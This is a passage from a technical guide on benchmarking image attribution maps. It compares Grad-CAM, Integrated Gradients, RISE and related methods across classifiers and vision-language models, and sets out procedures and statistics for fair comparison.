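| Guided Integrated Gradients, 40 anchors | 0.592 | 0.734 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.763 | 0.662 |
| XRAI with Integrated Gradients | 0.755 | 0.843 |
| XRAI with the guided version, 40 anchors | 0.771 | 0.866 |

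An anchor is a point on the straight line between the reference image and the photograph. The guided path has to pass through every anchor, so with 40 anchors it stays close to the Integrated Gradients path.

Grad-CAM scores 0.219 higher than Integrated Gradients on ImageNet but 0.032 lower on Open Images, so anyone who chose a method from the ImageNet scores would pick the lower-scoring one for Open Images. The two comparisons use different photographs and apparently different networks, so we can't tell which difference caused the reversal.

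The edge detector ignores the network, yet its score rises from 0.405 to 0.537, almost as high as Integrated Gradients scores on ImageNet. Integrated Gradients leads the edge detector by a similar amount in both columns (0.139 and 0.157), while Grad-CAM's lead over it shrinks from 0.358 to 0.125. Grad-CAM therefore seems to have got worse, rather than Integrated Gradients getting better.

Grad-CAM also does poorly on Open Images in the paper's localisation test, which compares the maps with human annotations. Its area under the ROC curve drops from 0.755 with the ImageNet ResNet to 0.474, below the edge detector's 0.606 and slightly below the 0.5 expected from a random map. The maps may have marked the background, or the researchers may have made a mistake in producing them. Both possibilities would be worth checking before drawing conclusions about Grad-CAM in general.

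The first column supports only the narrower claim that, on ImageNet photographs that met the paper's selection rules, Grad-CAM recovered this ResNet's softmax score with less added file size than Integrated Gradients did. The gap of 0.219 is unlikely to be due to chance if the SIC test used a sample about as large as the 3,838 photographs in the localisation test. XRAI's lead over Grad-CAM on MobileNet, 0.692 to 0.691, could be due to chance, and the table gives no confidence intervals.

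### Settings chosen after seeing the scores

The SIC table includes Guided Integrated Gradients in three versions, with 0, 20 and 40 anchors, which gives the method three chances at the top score. The number of anchors changes how it compares with plain Integrated Gradients on Open Images, where it scores lower with no anchors and higher with 40.

Adding anchors can also improve the SIC while worsening localisation. With the Inception network and black and white reference images, going from no anchors to 40 raised the SIC from 0.516 to 0.551 but lowered the localisation score from 0.738 to 0.706. On 165 retinal photographs, the localisation score was 0.619 without anchors and 0.863 with 20, compared with 0.833 for Integrated Gradients. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest 20 anchors as a reasonable default. A fair comparison would fix the number in advance, or choose it using images that aren't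 in the final test.

Another check of the guided method doesn't depend on altered-image scores. It follows a path from a photograph through two random points and back to the photograph. The correct attribution is defined as the average over all paths, and every closed path has a reverse that cancels it, so each pixel should get zero. Across 10,000 such loops, the guided method's mean squared error was between 3.6 and 5.2 times lower than that of Integrated Gradients. This supports the claim that the guided path adds less noise. But a method that gave every pixel zero would have zero error, so the check doesn't show that the guided maps find the right pixels.

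### Tables that mix models and explanations

In the SIC table, every row in a column explains the same network. In many recent tables the rows explain different networks, because some models produce their own explanations. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) describes one such model, IsoPartFormer, a vision transformer that divides an object into parts, processes each part separately and adds up the evidence from parts and pairs of parts. The paper compares its explanations with those of other methods on 200 bird photographs from CUB. The middle columns below give pixel deletion and insertion scores as percentages of the confidence on the full image. The last two columns show how far each method's order of parts beat a random order, in percentage points.

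| Explanation | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion gain, parts | Insertion gain, parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **9.1** | 80.3 | | |
| B-cos | 14.7 | 36.9 | | |
| SOP | 16.1 | **93.8** | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| PDiscoFormer | 16.6 | 86.2 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| IsoPartFormer | 17.2 | 86.2 | **15.7** | **16.7** |
| ProtoPNet | 53.0 | 53.7 | 10.7 | 9.5 |

Grad-CAM has the best deletion score and SOP has the best insertion score, but the methods in most rows explain different classifiers, so both results depend partly on the classifier as well as the maps. B-cos has the second-best deletion score and the worst insertion score. Both of its curves are low, as they would be for a network that loses confidence after almost any alteration. Such a network gets a good deletion score even with a mediocre map.

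SOP's results show why a random order is a useful control. SOP has the best pixel insertion score, but its order of regions barely beats a random one. The regions overlap almost completely, so removing any one of them first takes away nearly the same pixels. Together they cover about 21% of the image, and the high insertion score probably comes from separating that area from the rest. ProtoPNet has the worst deletion score of the nine explanations tested, but its order of parts beats a random one by about 10 points.

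IsoPartFormer's gains depend on how the tester removes a part. The gains of 15.7 and 16.7 come from dropping the part's tokens, which suits a model that processes parts separately. When Tomczyk and colleagues blanked out the pixels instead, the gains fell to 9.2 and 9.5, below PDiscoFormer's gains in the main comparison.

They also ran a pilot study in which 33 people tried to predict the models' decisions. Participants were right 51.5% of the time with IsoPartFormer's explanations, 46.5% with those of ProtoViT, another of the models, and 38.4% with Grad-CAM. ProtoViT's deletion score was 48.1, far worse than Grad-CAM's 9.1. The study is small and the models differ, but it adds to Colin and colleagues' evidence that a good deletion score doesn't predict how useful an explanation is to people.

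### One method as a control for several models

An auditor comparing different models can explain each one with its usual method, then explain all of them with the same method. Jia and colleagues did this with four classifiers for semiconductor wafers. They used Grad-CAM for three of the networks and Attention Rollout for the plain vision transformer (ViT-Tiny). Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes. They then explained all four networks with RISE, using 4,000 masks per image.

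The audit removed pixels in 20 steps, replacing them with zeros, and was later repeated on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured products. "Usual" means each network's usual explanation.

| Network | Wafers, deletion: usual | Wafers, deletion: RISE | Products, deletion: usual | Products, deletion: RISE | Products, insertion: usual | Products, insertion: RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
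| ResNet18 with attention | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.846 | 0.905 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.937 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.909 | 0.927 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.855 | 0.792 |

On wafers, the usual explanation methods make ViT-Tiny look far easier to explain than the other networks. With RISE, the four deletion scores are close together, so most of the gap must come from the explanation methods. Jia and colleagues also conclude this, and attribute the gap to how directly each method uses the network's own decision process and partly to how fine the maps are.

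Map resolution may explain much of the difference. A wafer map measures 64 by 64 pixels, and Swin-Tiny's last stage reduces it to a 2 by 2 grid. Its Grad-CAM map can therefore rank only four regions, whereas Attention Rollout ranks 256 patches. A random map on a 2 by 2 grid would show how well any four-cell map can score.

RISE is a useful control but not a neutral one, because it dims pixels to zero, as the wafer test does.

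On the product photographs, Grad-CAM has a better deletion score than RISE for all three networks that keep a spatial grid, but RISE has the better insertion score for two of them. Jia and colleagues' conclusion that Grad-CAM beats RISE for these three networks therefore holds only for deletion. For ViT-Tiny, RISE has the best deletion score and Attention Rollout has the best insertion score.

The DenseNet121 row casts doubt on the test. With RISE, the network's average confidence was 0.938 as the top-ranked pixels were removed and 0.937 as they were added. These networks label products as good or defective, and the audit used only defective ones. The network may treat a blank patch as a defect, which would keep its confidence in "defective" high whichever pixels the map marks. Running the same test on photographs of good products would help check this.

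### When the output is a sentence

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. There is no single class probability to record. Testers instead choose an answer, $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and measure how likely the model is to produce it from each altered image $I$:

$$\bar{\ell}(I) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, I), \qquad \mathrm{PPL}(I) = e^{-\bar{\ell}(I)}$$

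Mean log-likelihood falls when the model loses evidence for the answer, while perplexity rises. With perplexity, a good map therefore gets a high deletion score and a low insertion score, the reverse of the usual directions.

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, used the mean log-likelihood to test maps for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model. They scored the answer that the model itself had given for the intact image. They rescaled the result so that a blank image scores 0 and the original scores 100:

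$$100 \times \frac{\bar{\ell}(I_p) - \bar{\ell}(I_{\text{blank}})}{\bar{\ell}(I_{\text{original}}) - \bar{\ell}(I_{\text{blank}})}$$

Here $I_p$ is the image after changing a share $p$ of its pixels. They report the score at 5%, 15% and 30% instead of an area under the curve. Their own maps show how much each image patch adds directly to a token's logit through the attention layers, and need no extra run of the model. These are some of the results on 1,000 images from COCO Caption:

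| Map | Deletion, 5% | Deletion, 15% | Deletion, 30% | Insertion, 5% | Insertion, 15% | Insertion, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues' map | **70.96** | **59.45** | **50.34** | **0.06** | 14.39 | 45.22 |
| ATTN-LRP | 76.42 | 64.22 | 52.92 | −0.06 | 12.10 | **45.67** |
| TAM | 83.91 | 79.33 | 73.29 | 0.02 | **23.54** | 45.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.19 | 82.44 | 78.34 | −0.10 | 2.47 | 28.02 |

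Gong and colleagues' map scores best at every level of deletion, but a different map scores best at each level of insertion. The insertion scores are all close to zero at 5%, and the top three are within half a point at 30%, so only the 15% column shows a clear difference between the top maps. On a second dataset, OpenPSG, every map scored below zero at 5% insertion, meaning the answer was less likely with a few sharp patches visible than with a blank canvas. Isolated patches may look like a different picture to the model, as in the balloon example from the RISE paper.

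The paper then uses the maps to train the model, rewarding it when its map falls inside boxes that people drew around the relevant region. The share of the map inside the boxes rose from 19.3% to 30.1%. The paper describes this as more faithful reasoning, but overlap with the boxes measures localisation, and the model was trained to increase it.

*DEX-AR* uses perplexity to score a fixed correct answer, whatever the model would have written. The paper argues that if the model wrote a new answer for each altered image, those answers would be hard to score. Given an altered image of a coucal, for example, the model might write "a bird". A measure that counts matching words would penalise this heavily, and one that compares meanings would penalise it too little. Scoring a fixed answer avoids the problem, but if the model was wrong about the intact image, the explanation being tested is for an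 answer the model didn't give.

The main test replaces pixels with the dataset's mean colour in steps of 10%, up to 90%. It divides each perplexity by the one for the intact image and measures the area under the curve. These are the results for BakLLaVA on 5,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Map | Most important first (higher is better) | Least important first (lower is better) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
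| DEX-AR | 18.10 | 2.48 | 15.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.50 | 12.77 | 0.73 |
| Attention times gradient | 12.60 | 3.74 | 8.86 |
| Grad-CAM | 7.49 | 4.39 | 3.10 |
| RISE | 6.39 | 3.87 | 2.52 |

Integrated Gradients comes second in the first column, but the second column shows that removing the pixels it ranks lowest does almost as much damage as removing the ones it ranks highest. Its pixels are scattered, so removing them from either end of the ranking probably disrupts the picture. Its high score in the first column is therefore poor evidence that it found the important pixels.

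If removing pixels had no effect, the ratio would stay at 1 and the area would be 0.9, because the test stops at 90%. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, LLaVA-1.5 scores between 0.88 and 0.93 when the most important pixels are removed first. Removing them therefore hardly affected the answers on average, perhaps because the model could often guess them from the question. On ImageNet, every method's score for Florence-2 is below 0.9, so the expected answer tended to become more likely as the supposedly important pixels were removed. Small differences between methods in these columns mean little.

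Such results are hard to compare. Perplexity has no upper limit, so a few images can dominate an average. The paper also gives two formulas for the ratio. The appendix divides one perplexity by the other, while the main text first raises $e$ to the power of each. A rise in perplexity from 20 to 22 gives 1.1 by the appendix's formula and 7.4 by the main text's.

The change in perplexity also depends on the answer's length. Suppose that hiding an object makes its name ten times less likely and leaves the probabilities of the other words unchanged. Perplexity rises tenfold if the name is the whole answer, but only by a factor of $10^{1/6} \approx 1.47$ if it is one token in six. The model also receives the earlier words of the answer, so it may predict "dress" after "the woman is wearing a floral" without using the image. Scoring the words that depend on the image separately would reduce both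 problems. *DEX-AR* includes a dataset that would make this possible, because its sentences are built from templates and the filler words are therefore known.

### Setting up a comparison

The following procedure applies to classifiers and, with a likelihood in place of the class probability, to models that write text.

1. Decide what the map is for. Use insertion to find out whether the marked region is enough for the prediction, and deletion to find out whether the prediction depends on it.
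2. Write down the model and its exact weights, the output to measure and the class to explain. Add the replacement value, the step size and the rules for signs and ties. Fix each method's own settings at the same time.
3. Choose the images before computing any scores, and use the same ones for every method. State whether they include photographs that the model gets wrong.
4. Score a random map and an edge detector alongside the real maps. If the methods produce maps of different coarseness, add a random map on each method's grid.
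5. Repeat the test with several replacement values, such as black, the mean colour, blur and noise. If the winner changes, report that instead of averaging the scores.
6. Plot both curves, with the controls on the same axes, even if only one of them answers the question from the first step.
7. Subtract one method's score from the other's on each image, and give an interval for the mean difference.

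The choice of images can matter as much as the choice of method. Jia and colleagues used equal numbers of wafers from nine classes, although about 85% of the labelled wafers have no defect pattern. In their balanced sample, the deletion scores were 0.211 for ViT-Tiny and 0.432 for Swin-Tiny. On wafers without a defect pattern, they were 0.593 and 0.609. If those wafers made up 85% of the sample, the averages would be roughly 0.53 and 0.58, and the gap between the two models would shrink from 0.22 to 0.05. The balanced sample suits a study of defects, but it doesn't represent the usual mix of wafers on a production line.

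It also helps to look at the maps before scoring them. Some of Jia and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps were zero everywhere, mostly for wafers without a defect pattern. A blank map has no pixel order, so its score depends on how the software breaks ties.

### Software and its defaults

Three open-source libraries cover most of these tests. Xplique computes insertion and deletion scores, Quantus has pixel flipping and related tests, and PAIR's saliency library computes the SIC and AIC. Their defaults differ and can change between versions, so a report should state the settings used as well as the library.

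Xplique's default of 10 steps is coarse for photographs. Its insertion and deletion tests both replace pixels with zero by default, so the insertion test starts from a constant image instead of the blurred one used in the RISE paper. By default, Quantus replaces one feature at a time, which is slow on large images, and sets it to "black", defined as the lowest value in the input, which isn't always zero.

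By default, the function in PAIR's library skips an image if the model's score on the intact version is below 0.8, and it carries the highest recovered share forward so that the curve never falls.

Some functions return only an average over the images. The last step of the procedure needs a score for each image, so a tester may have to run these functions on one image at a time.

### Deciding whether there is a winner

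Suppose that a tester scores methods A and B on the same 500 images. A's insertion score is higher by 0.012 on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of images, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side:

$$0.012 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.15}{\sqrt{500}} = 0.012 \pm 0.013$$

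The interval runs from about −0.001 to 0.025, which includes zero, so the test doesn't show which method is better. The methods aren't necessarily equally good, since A could still be ahead by as much as 0.025. If the true difference is 0.012, the tester would need about 1,225 images to have an 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes zero.

Using the differences matters because some images are easy for every method and others are hard for all. Suppose each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. If the tester treated the two sets of scores as unrelated, the interval would run from about −0.019 to 0.043, more than twice as wide as the one calculated from the differences. For the same reason, separate intervals for two methods are a poor guide to the difference between them. Jia and colleagues' intervals for the ResNet (0.474 to 0.515) and DenseNet121 (0.503 to 0.548) overlap,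 although they say that their four networks' intervals don't. Testing whether these two networks differ requires the difference between their scores on each image, which the separate intervals don't show.

The original softmax information curve gives no score for a single image, so a tester has to resample the photographs to get an interval for the difference in area between the two methods' curves. The tester draws 500 photographs at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and computes both curves from the points that belong to those photographs. Each draw must keep all the points from a photograph together, because they aren't independent of one another. After 2,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences in area form the interval.

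With more than two methods, some pairs will differ by chance. Five methods make ten pairs, and ten independent comparisons at the 95% level would have about a 40% chance of at least one false winner. A simple correction is to use a 99.5% interval for each of the ten pairs.

These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of images. Jia and colleagues point out that their 594 measurements per network come from three training runs, so their intervals don't fully describe how the results would vary with retraining. Claims about an architecture, unlike claims about one deployed model, require testing several trained copies.

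A method with a clearly higher average score may still score lower on many images. If the 500 differences followed a normal distribution, A would score higher on only about 53% of the images. Reporting the actual percentage beside the interval helps someone who has to explain a single prediction judge how far to rely on the average.
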